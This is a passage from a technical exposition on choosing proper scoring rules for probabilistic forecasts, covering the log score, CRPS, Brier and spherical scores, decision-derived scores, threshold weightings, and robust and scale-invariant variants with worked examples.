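The problem can arise by accident. Maat and Bloem (2026) describe a neural network that predicts how long a musician will hold a note, which the MIDI standard for digital music records in whole ticks of about five milliseconds. A natural approach treats the ticks as continuous and minimises squared error, which is equivalent to using the log score with a normal forecast of fixed spread. The fixed spread prevents spikes from forming. If the network also predicted the spread, it could shrink the spread towards zero wherever it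 could predict the exact tick, and the score would grow without limit.

The remedy is to score the probability of the interval that rounds to the recorded value y. For data rounded to whole numbers, that probability is F(y + ½) − F(y − ½), which cannot exceed 1, so the log score cannot exceed zero. Metaculus likewise uses probabilities rather than densities for discrete questions.

### Why more data do not settle the ranking

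The two normal fits change places when the rule changes, however many outcomes the forecaster observes. Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives conditions under which this cannot happen. All proper rules agree on the ranking of two forecasters if

- one forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more
- neither forecast contains estimation error
- both models are correct.

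Under these conditions, each forecaster states the true distribution given what he or she knows. Given what the better-informed forecaster knows, no other forecast, including the less-informed forecaster's, has a higher expected score under a proper rule. This still holds after averaging over occasions, so every proper rule ranks the better-informed forecaster at least as high as the other. If any of the conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the rule, partly because rules weight decision thresholds differently.

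In practice at least one condition usually fails. Patton simulated 10,000 observations resembling daily US stock returns, with changing volatility and a long left tail. He compared a normal distribution, with its variance estimated from the previous 100 days, with the empirical distribution of those 100 days, which can take any shape but has more estimation error. He scored both with a weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap between the cumulative distributions of the forecast and the outcome by a chosen weight at each threshold. The normal forecast scored better when the weights were equal for both tails or favoured the right tail. The empirical distribution scored better when more than about three-quarters of the weight went to the function emphasising the left tail. Someone managing the risk of large losses would therefore choose a different forecast from someone interested in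 the whole distribution, even though both used proper rules.

The ranking of correct models can also change with the loss function when the forecasters know different things. In another of Patton's examples, one forecaster sees a signal that moves the outcome up or down by one, and the other sees a warning of a rare crisis that lowers it by five. Each forecasts the correct mean given what they know. Their ranking still depends on how the loss function weights overprediction and underprediction, even though every loss function in the comparison makes the true mean the best forecast.

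Real forecasts give weaker evidence that the ranking depends on the loss function. Patton compared one-year inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Michigan survey of consumers and the staff of the US Federal Reserve, using data from 1982 to 2016. By squared error, the Federal Reserve came first and the consumers last, but other loss functions suited to mean forecasts reversed parts of this order. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the reversals could be due to chance. In one comparison of two individual professional forecasters, the same one did better under every loss function Patton tried.

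### Errors towards and away from certainty

The difference between rules is partly systematic. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares how different rules score forecasts whose errors are equal in size but opposite in sign. The rules include the spherical score, which is also strictly proper and divides the probability given to the outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

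When an event has true probability 0.7, as in the earlier example, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 both miss by 0.2. The log score ranks the more uncertain forecast higher, and the Brier score ranks the two equally. The spherical score ranks the more confident forecast higher, with an expected score of 0.729 for 0.9 and 0.707 for 0.5. Machete proves that this pattern holds for yes-or-no events whenever the true probability is not 0.5 and both forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1. For continuous outcomes, the log and spherical scores differ in the same way under certain symmetry conditions, and the CRPS ranks mirror-image errors equally.

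The log score can rank a larger error on the cautious side above a smaller one on the confident side. With a true probability of 0.7, it ranks 0.5 above every forecast higher than about 0.86. This asymmetry fades quickly as errors shrink. The log-score divergence for a forecast of 0.9 is nearly twice that for 0.5, but the divergences for 0.72 and 0.68 differ by only about 5%. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters most when the forecasts are badly wrong.

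The log score does not always favour wide distributions. If both forecasts are too uncertain, it tends to favour the less uncertain one. Du also gives an example with normal distributions in which the errors are not mirror images. The truth is N(0, 1), and the forecasts have standard deviations of σ and 1/σ, with σ above 1. The log score ranks the wider forecast higher, the CRPS ranks the narrower one higher, and the spherical score ranks them equally.

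Machete suggests the spherical score for inflation forecasts, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation could cause panic buying, and the log score for drought forecasts, because understating the risk could leave water companies unprepared. These concerns are sensible, but neither score includes the actual cost of panic or of a water shortage. When nobody can estimate those costs, whether a rule favours overstating or understating risk is at best a rough guide to choosing one.

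### Checks a forecaster can run

To check whether a few cases decide the result, a forecaster can calculate how much the worst 1% of cases contribute to the total score. With continuous outcomes, this calculation should use the difference between two forecasts' log scores, because the worst cases' share of a single forecast's total depends on the units. Changing from metres to centimetres, for example, shifts every log density by the same constant.

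In the worked example, the log-score fit leads the CRPS fit by an average of 1.18 per outcome. The most extreme 1% of outcomes account for 91% of that lead. Without them, the log-score fit is still slightly ahead, but removing the most extreme 2% reverses the ranking, so it is worth trying several cut-offs.

Choi and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which 80% of the data come from N(0, 1) and 20% from N(0, 10²). The candidates are N(0, 1) and a heavy-tailed t distribution centred at 3, where few outcomes fall. The t distribution has the higher expected log score, about −3.9 compared with −11.3 for the normal. On the 80% of outcomes from N(0, 1), however, the normal has the higher expected score, −1.4 compared with −3.5. Choi and colleagues use this example to argue for model-selection scores that limit the influence of low-density outcomes. The example is also a reason to look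 for a third candidate, because the normal leaves out the behaviour of a fifth of the data and is therefore a poor alternative.

Removing cases is only a diagnostic, because a trimmed average is not a proper score. A forecaster who knew that the worst 1% would not count could ignore the tails. The removed cases also need to be checked individually, since a recording error is a reason to correct the data, while a genuine crash or flood is a reason to improve the model.

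A calibration histogram shows where a forecast goes wrong. For each outcome y, the forecaster calculates F(y), the probability the forecast gave to values at or below y. If the forecasts are correct, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each bar in a ten-bar histogram should hold 10% of cases. For the log-score fit, the two middle bars hold 22% each and the four outermost bars about 2% each, which shows that the forecast is too wide in the centre.

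For the CRPS fit, every bar holds between 9% and 11% of outcomes, so the histogram looks almost perfect. Only finer bars at the ends reveal the problem: the lowest and highest 0.5% of the forecast distribution each contain about 2.2% of outcomes, more than four times as many as they should. A forecaster who cares about extremes should check the ends separately, which requires enough data. With 200 outcomes, each of those end bars would contain only one outcome on average if the forecast were correct.

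The last check is to rank the forecasts under a second rule that treats the tails differently from the log score, such as the CRPS. If the order stays the same, the choice between the two rules doesn't affect which forecast to use, though a third rule might give a different order. If the order reverses, the forecaster has to decide which errors matter. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) provides statistical tests that compare forecasts across a family of loss functions, which avoids relying on one or two convenient choices.

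### Users who need the tails

Some users need a score that responds strongly to rare outcomes. An insurer, for example, can survive many small errors but fail because of one large claim. Jewson and colleagues recommend the KL divergence when tail behaviour is very important or the forecaster believes the model's tails are correct, and say it may also suit very small samples. They also mention betting and setting odds, where losses may have no limit. The CRPS fit in the worked example would be dangerous for such users.

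But a score that responds strongly to rare outcomes does not necessarily produce a good forecast of them. In the worked example, an outcome larger than 10 in absolute value occurs about once in 63 cases, while the log-score fit gives it a probability of about 1 in 24,000. The wild outcomes raised s from 1 to 2.44. It rose no further because the log score also depends on the density given to the other 95% of outcomes.

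A user who cares only about outcomes beyond ±10 could instead use any strictly proper rule to score the forecast probability of that event. The best-fitting value would then be s ≈ 4.15, which gives the event exactly the right probability. This forecast would be useless for most other purposes, since its nominal 50% interval covers about 96% of outcomes. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* lists large portfolio losses, inflation targets and temperature ranges as applications where evaluation needs to focus on a particular region. For these users, the weight on rare outcomes should depend on the region and how serious errors there are, but the log score sets that weight the same way for everyone.

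## Deriving a scoring rule from the decision

When a user knows what decision a forecast will inform, that decision defines a scoring rule, in which the weight on each kind of error follows from the loss it causes. The user therefore does not have to choose among standard rules by their general properties.

### From actions to a score

The construction has four steps:

1. List the actions open to the user.
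2. Write down the utility U(a, y) of each action a under each outcome y.
3. For a forecast P, find the action a_P that would have the highest expected utility if P were true.
4. When the outcome y occurs, score the forecast by the utility which that action earned, S(P, y) = U(a_P, y).

Deriving a scoring rule from a decision gives the decision-induced score. Suppose a fruit grower must decide in the evening whether to protect an orchard against frost. Protection costs $2,000, and a frost destroys $10,000 worth of fruit if the orchard is unprotected.

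| Action | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | −2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing has an expected utility of −10p, so protecting is better when p exceeds 0.2. A forecast above 0.2 therefore scores −2 whatever happens. A forecast of 0.2 or less scores −10 after a frost and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is 0.25, a forecast of 0.15 averages −2.5. A forecast of 0.9 is much further off but averages −2, the same as a forecast of 0.25, because it leads the grower to the right action.

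When a Bayesian forecast exists only as simulated draws, the user averages the utility of each action over the draws and picks the action with the highest average. Rare events require many draws, because 50 draws give probabilities only in steps of 0.02, which is too coarse for someone who would act at a probability of 0.01.

The utilities can be measured in money if the sums are small relative to the user's wealth. If one bad frost would bankrupt a grower, the grower should enter a loss larger than 10.

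### Why the score is proper

Let Q be the true distribution. A forecaster who states Q leads the user to a_Q, which by definition has the highest expected utility under Q. Any other forecast P leads to some action a_P, which cannot do better:

S(P, Q) = E_Q[U(a_P, Y)] ≤ E_Q[U(a_Q, Y)] = S(Q, Q)

Dawid and Musio (2014) use this argument in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* to show that almost any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule. If two actions tie, the user only has to decide in advance which one to take.

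The score is often not strictly proper, because two forecasts that lead to the same action always score the same. This is unavoidable with a finite number of actions, since there are infinitely many forecasts and some must lead to the same action. The score may not be strictly proper even with a continuous range of actions. Suppose each unsold loaf costs a baker 1 and each missed sale costs 3. The best number to bake is the 75th percentile of the demand forecast, so two forecasts with the same 75th percentile score the same, however much they differ elsewhere.

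The lack of strictness does this baker no harm, because the differences that the score ignores cost nothing. It becomes a problem if the costs change or someone else uses the forecast. One remedy is to add a small multiple of a strictly proper rule such as the CRPS. The true distribution maximises the expected value of both parts and is the only forecast that maximises the second, so the sum is strictly proper.

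Conversely, every proper rule comes from some decision problem. Given a proper rule S, let the actions be forecasts, and let the utility of choosing P when y occurs be S(P, y). Because S is proper, the best choice for someone who believes Q is Q, so the score induced by this decision problem is S. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) gives this proof for general outcome spaces, and *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) states the result in both directions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) adds that rules with scores between 0 and 1 correspond to decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. The log score has no lower limit, so it cannot come from a decision problem with bounded losses.

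Anyone who uses a standard rule therefore accepts some set of payoffs, which may differ from their own. We learn little about those payoffs from the proof, because it treats choosing a forecast as the decision, and most people don't face that decision. For yes-or-no events, the payoffs can be described more informatively.

### The threshold for a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the user can either act or wait. Let H be the harm of acting instead of waiting if the event does not happen (a false alarm), and M the harm of waiting instead of acting if it does (a miss). Acting is better when pM > (1 − p)H, which means

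p > c, where c = H/(H + M)

For the grower, H = 2 and M = 10 − 2 = 8, so c = 0.2. Dividing both harms by H + M turns the cost of a false alarm into c and the cost of a miss into 1 − c. The score, measured against the best action in hindsight, is then

- S_c(p, y) = −c if p > c and the event does not happen
- S_c(p, y) = −(1 − c) if p ≤ c and the event happens
- S_c(p, y) = 0 otherwise.

Measuring against hindsight changes no comparison between forecasts, because it subtracts a term that depends only on the outcome.

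Let q be the true probability. The expected cost is (1 − q)c for acting and q(1 − c) for waiting. The difference is c − q, so a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold loses |q − c| on average, and one on the right side loses nothing. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) proves this as a lemma. In the grower's case, a forecast of 0.15 when the truth is 0.25 loses 0.05 in these units, or 0.5 after multiplying by H + M = 10, which is the gap between −2.5 and −2 found above.

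A wrong decision therefore adds little expected loss when the true probability is close to the threshold, and the loss does not depend on how far the forecast is past the threshold on the wrong side.

### Standard rules as mixtures of thresholds

Suppose the grower has a third action, a light cover that costs 0.5 and saves half the crop, so its utility is −5.5 with frost and −0.5 without. Doing nothing is now best up to a frost probability of 0.1, the light cover between 0.1 and 0.3, and full protection above 0.3, which makes two thresholds instead of one. The score is 5 × S_0.1 + 5 × S_0.3, plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

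Further actions add further thresholds, and in the limit there is a weight w(c) at every threshold:

S(p, y) = ∫ S_c(p, y) w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to 1

Schervish showed in 1989 that, under some technical conditions, essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, extending a 1966 result by Shuford and colleagues. The weight w may include spikes at single thresholds. Conversely, any mixture with non-negative weights is proper. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, the rule is strictly proper, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*.

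For the Brier score, the weight is constant, w(c) = 2. If the event does not happen, the forecast incurs a loss at every threshold below p, so the score is −∫ 2c dc from 0 to p, or −p². If the event happens, the forecast incurs a loss at every threshold above p, and the score is −(1 − p)². For the log score, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). If the event happens, the score is −∫ (1/c) dc from p to 1, which equals log p. In general, w is the second derivative of the convex function G that generates the rule.

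| Rule | Weight w(c) | At c = 0.5 | At c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log score | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 101 |
| Spherical score | [c² + (1 − c)²]^(−3/2) | 2.83 | 1.03 |

The expected loss from stating p when the true probability is q is the sum of |q − c| w(c) over the thresholds between p and q. This explains the pattern Machete found. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 leads to the wrong decision at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and a forecast of 0.5 does so at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. The log score puts more weight on the first range, the spherical score puts more on the second, and the Brier score weights them equally.

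The weight combines how many users have a given threshold with how much each has at stake. If there is one user at every threshold, the Brier score implies that each user's losses from a false alarm and a miss add up to 2. At c = 0.005, a false alarm loses 0.01 and a miss loses 1.99. Under the log score, the losses are 1/(1 − c) for a false alarm and 1/c for a miss, or about 1 and 200 at the same threshold. The smaller loss is always between 1 and 2, while the larger grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. The log score's losses resemble those of a population in which everyone can buy a precaution at about the same price and some people face enormous losses without it.

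Selten's objection that the log score gives too much weight to tiny probabilities is therefore fair if nobody would act on them, but less convincing if somebody with a lot to lose would.

The Brier and log scores can also rank real forecasts differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (−0.184 against −0.193, where higher is better). But the Korean forecasts had a log score of minus infinity, because they gave probability zero to an outcome that occurred. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts did better than the Korean ones at every threshold, so every proper rule ranks that pair the same way.

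*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) checked the log score's weights by simulation. Two sources with independent evidence each gave a probability that an answer was faulty. The user could send the answer for review at cost c, or release it and lose 1 if it was faulty. The simulation compared averaging the two probabilities with multiplying their odds, which gave the correct combined probability. At c = 0.5 the two methods always led to the same decision. At c = 0.2 the loss per answer exceeded that of perfect foresight by 0.182 with averaging and 0.165 with the correct method. Adding up the extra loss from averaging, relative to the correct method, over all thresholds c with weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gave the difference in log score, 0.0891 bits per answer.

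### Two forecasters and two users

Suppose the cases fall into two groups of equal size. The event's true probability is 0.5 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. Forecaster A states 0.5 and 0.0001, while forecaster B states 0.6 and 0.01. Each is right about one group and wrong about the other. The table gives each forecaster's average loss relative to stating the true probabilities.

| Measure | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better forecaster |
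|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.018 | 0.010 | B |
| Brier score | 0.00005 | 0.005 | A |
| Decision with c = 0.55 | 0 | 0.025 | A |
| Decision with c = 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0 | B |

A user with c = 0.55 should not act in either group. B's forecast of 0.6 leads this user to act in the first group, which loses |0.5 − 0.55| = 0.05 there and 0.025 on average over both groups. A user with c = 0.005 should act in both groups. A's forecast of 0.0001 leads this user not to act in the second group, which loses |0.01 − 0.005| = 0.005 there and 0.0025 on average over both groups.

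The two users' losses are in different units, because each is a fraction of that user's own H + M. If a false alarm costs both users $1,000, then H + M is about $1,800 for the first user and $200,000 for the second. B therefore costs the first user about $45 per case and A costs the second user $500 per case, even though the second user's loss is ten times smaller as a fraction of H + M.

Most users would notice no difference. A's errors matter only for thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.01, and B's only for those between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone with c = 0.2 makes the right decision with either forecaster.

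In this mixture, about 61% of A's log loss comes from thresholds below 0.001, where a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Without those thresholds, A's average loss falls to 0.007 and A ranks above B. The choice between the two forecasters under the log score therefore depends on whether the application has users with thresholds that low.

### Forecast skill and decision skill in the weather

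In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2026) tested whether standard scores identify the weather model that leads to better decisions. They compared the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each model produced 50 simulated outcomes per forecast for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. For every forecast, Raeth and Ludwig found the action with the lowest expected loss and then recorded the actual loss, which is the decision-induced score with the sign reversed.

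They found no published cost functions for decisions of this kind, so they built a range of plausible ones. In the frost task, plants die below a critical temperature between −4 and 4 °C, survive at three or more degrees above it, and suffer partial damage in between. Missed protection has weight r and unnecessary protection has weight 1 − r. The user should therefore protect when the expected share of damage exceeds 1 − r. This is the same threshold rule as before, with partial damage in place of a yes-or-no event. The heat task has the same form, with critical temperatures from 30 to 38 °C. In the third task, a wind-farm operator promises a level of output and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

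| Task | Standard comparison | Costs with the machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead | Similar CRPS | Up to 15% lower for low critical temperatures, up to 11% higher for higher ones |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | Similar CRPS | Up to 9% lower for high critical temperatures |
| Wind power | Very similar CRPS beyond one day ahead | Slightly lower |

The frost result is the most informative because the better model changed between growers whose crops differed only in cold tolerance. Raeth and Ludwig doubt that a systematic bias in either model explains this. Their calibration histograms showed no such bias at the longest lead times, and the models still differed in how well they anticipated costs when both kinds of mistake cost the same. They suggest that the wind task agreed better with the CRPS because its decisions span the whole range of outcomes and it penalises errors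 fairly evenly.

The study is better evidence that rankings can change than it is of how much money is at stake. The percentages are the largest differences across many hypothetical tasks, based on a single year of forecasts. Raeth and Ludwig also checked each model against a different record of the observed weather, which may explain part of the difference.

They also report a cost gap, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual costs. The gap is a useful check on a user's budget but a poor way to choose a forecast. In the wind task, switching the turbines off has a fixed, known cost, so a forecast that always led to that action would have a cost gap of zero but be useless.

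### Unknown users and many users

A forecaster who publishes for many users, or is unsure of one user's costs, can still apply the mixture. If π(c) is the share of users with threshold c, or the probability that a single user has it, and k(c) is their average stake H + M, then the average utility over users corresponds to the weight

w(c) = π(c) × k(c)

*Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes using a single spike of weight for one application, several spikes for several applications, and a smooth curve for a continuous range of them.

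Suppose the forecaster knows only that the thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and spreads the weight evenly over that range. The resulting rule is the Brier score, computed after raising any forecast below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowering any forecast above 0.3 to 0.3. The rule is proper because the adjusted forecast is used for both outcomes. Differences that would not change any of these users' decisions do not affect the score, so forecasters A and B tie.

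Beta distributions give smoother weights, with w(c) proportional to c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, and α = β = 0 gives the log score. If α is smaller than β, the weight shifts towards low thresholds. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses α = 2 and β = 4 to score AI agents that forecast whether they will succeed at a task, and presents a shift towards low thresholds as a way to emphasise overconfidence. However, at low thresholds a miss incurs a larger loss than a false alarm. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, an agent that is certain of success and fails loses 1/3, while one that is certain of failure and succeeds loses 2/3. Deterring false certainty of success requires putting more weight on high thresholds.

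Measures that look neutral can also give some cost ratios more weight than others. The area under the ROC curve is a popular measure of how well a classifier separates cases from non-cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts David Hand's result that, for a calibrated classifier, this measure amounts to a weighted average over cost ratios, with weights that few users would want. For medicine, the paper proposes fixing the cost ratio and averaging over how common the disease might be. This suits a hospital that knows its costs but expects its mix of patients to change.

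Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that if forecasts are calibrated, so that events given a probability of 0.3 happen 30% of the time, no user with bounded utility could have gained by consistently responding to some forecast value with a different action. But calibration does not determine which of two forecasters is better. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other by the quadratic score but worse by the spherical score.

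### Rules tailored to a utility function

Users may also differ in their attitude to risk. In 2011 Johnstone and colleagues built proper scoring rules from a decision maker's utility function, as Hu and Kash (2025) recount in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*. For example, a gambler with wealth 1 bets at even odds, putting a share a on an event and the rest against it. The gambler ends with 2a if the event happens and 2(1 − a) if it does not. The gambler chooses the share that maximizes expected utility under the forecast, and the score is the utility of the final wealth.

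| Utility of wealth W | Best share when p = 0.7 | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| √W | 0.84 | Spherical score, times √2 |
| log W | 0.70 | Log score, plus a constant |
| −1/W | 0.60 | −½[1 + √((1 − p)/p)] if the event happens |

For the first row, the gambler maximises p√(2a) + (1 − p)√(2(1 − a)), and setting the derivative to zero gives a = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If the event happens, the utility is √2 × p/√(p² + (1 − p)²), which is √2 times the spherical score. The third gambler is the most cautious, and the matching rule puts even more weight on extreme thresholds than the log score does. A gambler who cares only about expected wealth bets everything on the more likely outcome, so the only threshold that matters is 0.5.

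Only the logarithmic gambler can ignore the odds, because changing them adds the same term to every forecast's log score. For the other two gamblers, changing the odds changes the scoring rule itself. A tailored rule therefore has to reflect the terms of the decision as well as the user's attitude to risk, and it needs updating when those terms change.

### Forecasting contests

Contest organisers rarely know who will use the forecasts, and they have chosen different scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score. The Brier score weights users equally, whatever probability threshold they act on, while the log score gives much more weight to those who act on very small or very large probabilities. A forecaster who does well on one platform may therefore do less well on the other, even with the same forecasts on the same questions.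 In an empirical study by Merkle and Steyvers, described by Hu and Kash, some proper rules ranked forecasters very similarly and others clearly differently.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a contest in which AI models forecast events traded on a prediction market. It reports the Brier score, a calibration error and the return from betting on the forecasts. On 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, Grok-4 ranked second of five featured models by Brier score and fourth by return, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked third by Brier score and second by return. The confidence intervals overlap, so these changes in rank may be due to chance.

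The three measures are also different in kind. Calibration error is not a substitute for a proper score, because a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency has none. The betting return, by contrast, is a decision-induced score. The simulated bettor spends one dollar per market, on "yes" if the forecast is at least the market price and on "no" otherwise, so the price acts as the threshold c. A winning dollar on "yes" pays 1/c and a winning dollar on "no" pays 1/(1 − c). If the true probability is q, betting on the wrong side loses

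|q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c)| = |q − c|/(c(1 − c))

This is the log score's weight, applied at one threshold per market instead of at every threshold. The return therefore depends only on which side of the price a forecast falls, and markets priced near 0 or 1 carry the most weight. Scoring by return suits someone who intends to bet a fixed sum in each market. An organiser with no such user in mind could publish the losses at several thresholds next to the headline score, so that readers can look up the loss at their own threshold.

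## Picking an established rule when the loss is only partly known

Many users cannot write down a full utility function but know something about which errors matter. A hospital planner may want forecasts close to the actual number of admissions, while an insurer may care mostly about the largest claims. This partial knowledge is often enough to choose an established rule, if the user knows what the rule rewards and where it fails. In the formulas below, X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast P.

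### Closeness to the outcome

If harm grows roughly in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome, the CRPS is the natural choice. The energy score generalises it by raising distances to a power b:

ES(P, y) = ½E|X − X′|ᵇ − E|X − y|ᵇ, with b between 0 and 2

Setting b = 1 gives the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper for 0 < b < 2, among forecasts for which E|X|ᵇ is finite. At b = 2 it equals minus the squared error of the forecast's mean, so it cannot distinguish forecasts with the same mean.

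Raising the power b shifts most of the penalty from frequent errors to large ones. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) shows how much this can matter by comparing five models that predict sin(x) for x between −3 and 3. Each model states a single number with certainty, so the first term of the energy score is zero and the score is −|error|^b. Model A is always 0.1 too high. Model B is exact except when x is within 0.2 of zero, where it is 2 too high. The table gives their ranks among the five models, with average scores in brackets.

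| Model | b = 0.2 | b = 1.073 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small constant error | 2nd (−0.631) | 1st (−0.085) | 1st (−0.010) |
| B, rare large error | 1st (−0.077) | 2nd (−0.140) | 4th (−0.267) |

The ranking of models A and B reverses at a power of about 0.90. Because these forecasts have no spread, the example shows only how the power weights errors of different sizes, but it does suggest a way to choose b. Model B is wrong in one case out of 15, so it is the worse model for anyone who considers an error of 2 more than 15 times as bad as an error of 0.1. A user who can make a few comparisons like this can choose a power without writing down a whole utility function.

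### Resistance to outliers

Rules also differ in how far a single surprising outcome can move the average score. The table shows four scores for the forecast N(0, 1). The last two columns use rules explained below.

| Outcome | Log score | CRPS | Robust CRPS, c = 2 | β-score, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −0.23 | −0.27 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −0.09 |
| 5 | −13.42 | −4.44 | −1.49 | −0.14 |

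Under a normal forecast, the log score falls with the square of the distance between the outcome and the forecast's center, while the CRPS falls in proportion to that distance. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, point out that both scores fall in proportion to the distance under a Laplace forecast, which has heavier tails than the normal. Bolin and Wallin call a rule robust only if its score stays bounded however extreme the outcome, and neither the log score nor the CRPS meets that standard.

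The β-score does if β is greater than 1:

S(P, y) = p(y)^(β−1)/(β − 1) − (1/β) ∫ p(x)^β dx

The first term rewards density at the outcome and cannot fall below zero, so an outcome where the forecast density is almost zero scores only slightly worse than one where it is low. The second term penalises concentrated forecasts and keeps the rule proper. As β approaches 1, the rule becomes the log score, apart from a constant.

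In the earlier example, where 5% of outcomes came from a faulty instrument, the best-fitting standard deviation was 2.44 under the log score and 1.10 under the CRPS. Under the β-score with β = 2, it is 1.04, close to the value of 1 that describes the other 95%. The β-score also reverses the result in Choi and colleagues' example, where the log score ranked an off-centre t distribution above the normal distribution that described 80% of the data. With β = 2, the normal has an expected score of about 0.09 and the t distribution −0.06. The discussion of model selection below covers how to choose β.

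The β-score requires a density and the integral of its power, which may be hard to compute. The robust CRPS needs only simulated draws. It replaces each distance in the CRPS with a capped distance:

S(P, y) = ½E min(|X − X′|, c) − E min(|X − y|, c)

The penalty stops growing once a miss exceeds the cap c, but the cap is in the units of the outcome. A cap of 10 protects against an outlier of 50 but does nothing about an outlier of 3 in a series that normally varies by 0.1. According to Bolin and Wallin, constructing a proper rule that protects against both kinds of outlier is an open problem.

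Robust rules suit data with recording errors, or with rare events that don't matter to the user. They are the wrong choice for an insurer or anyone else who needs accurate forecasts of the tails. The β-score rewards narrow spikes on rounded values even more than the log score does, so forecasts of rounded data should again be scored as probabilities instead of densities.

### Series of differing volatility

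An average score often combines cases that are easy to predict with cases that are hard. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so if the outcome and the forecast are both ten times as spread out, the same relative error produces ten times the loss. Suppose a calm series follows N(0, 0.1²) and a volatile one follows N(0, 1). Forecaster A is right about the calm series but states a standard deviation of 1.4 for the volatile one. Forecaster B is right about the volatile series but states 0.2 for the calm one, twice the true value. The table gives each forecaster's expected loss on the series they get wrong.

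| Forecaster | CRPS | Log score | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, volatile series 40% too wide | 0.019 | 0.092 | 0.037 |
| B, calm series 100% too wide | 0.009 | 0.318 | 0.137 |

The CRPS ranks B higher, although B's relative error is much larger. Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS avoids this by dividing the error by the spread that the forecast itself implies:

S(P, y) = −E|X − y| / E|X − X′| − ½ log E|X − X′|

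The division alone would let forecasters shrink their penalty by stating a huge spread, so the logarithm adds a penalty that grows with the stated spread. The resulting rule is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean and uses the same two averages over simulated draws as the CRPS. Like the log score, it gives a small error in the centre or spread, measured relative to the true spread, the same penalty in a calm series as in a volatile one.

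Bolin and Wallin tested the rules on 500 simulated series of 600 observations each, with volatility that rose and fell over time. They counted how often each rule gave the correct model a better average score than models with the wrong variance. The scaled CRPS and the log score did so almost equally often, and the CRPS did so considerably less often.

Another common remedy is a skill score, which expresses a forecast's average score relative to that of a reference forecast. Skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. Multiplying each case's score by a weight fixed before anyone makes a forecast, such as the reciprocal of last year's volatility, keeps the rule proper.

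Calm and volatile series should not always get equal weight. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where a scale-invariant rule would give each person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one. Likewise, a grid operator who pays per megawatt of error should give more weight to windy days, when errors are larger. The scaled CRPS suits users who care about relative errors. It is no more robust to outliers than the CRPS, and it is undefined for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, because the spread in the denominator is then zero.

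The β-score has the opposite bias to the CRPS. With β = 2, it penalizes the same relative mistake ten times as heavily in the calm series as in the volatile one, so a user who chooses it to limit the influence of outliers may get an average dominated by the easiest cases.

### A mean, a quantile or an interval

Some users need only one number from the forecast. A scoring function s(x, y) scores a single number x, instead of a whole distribution, against the outcome y. It is consistent for a summary, such as the mean, if stating the true value of that summary gives the best expected score, and strictly consistent if every other number gives a worse one.

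| Summary | Scoring function s(x, y) |
|---|---|
| Mean | −(x − y)² |
| Median | −\|x − y\| |
| Quantile at level τ | −(1{y ≤ x} − τ)(x − y) |
| Expectile at level τ | −\|1{y ≤ x} − τ\|(x − y)² |

The quantile score uses the same step 1{y ≤ x} as the CRPS, so its penalty is τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds x and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. At τ = 0.75, a unit of shortage is penalized three times as heavily as a unit of surplus, as for the baker in the previous section. An expectile is the squared-error counterpart of a quantile, and at τ = 0.5 it is the mean.

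Calculating the summary from a forecast and then scoring that summary gives a rule that is proper but, as in the baker's case, usually not strictly proper. The user also has to match the scoring function to the summary. For example, someone who asks for a mean but scores it by absolute error rewards forecasters for stating the median.

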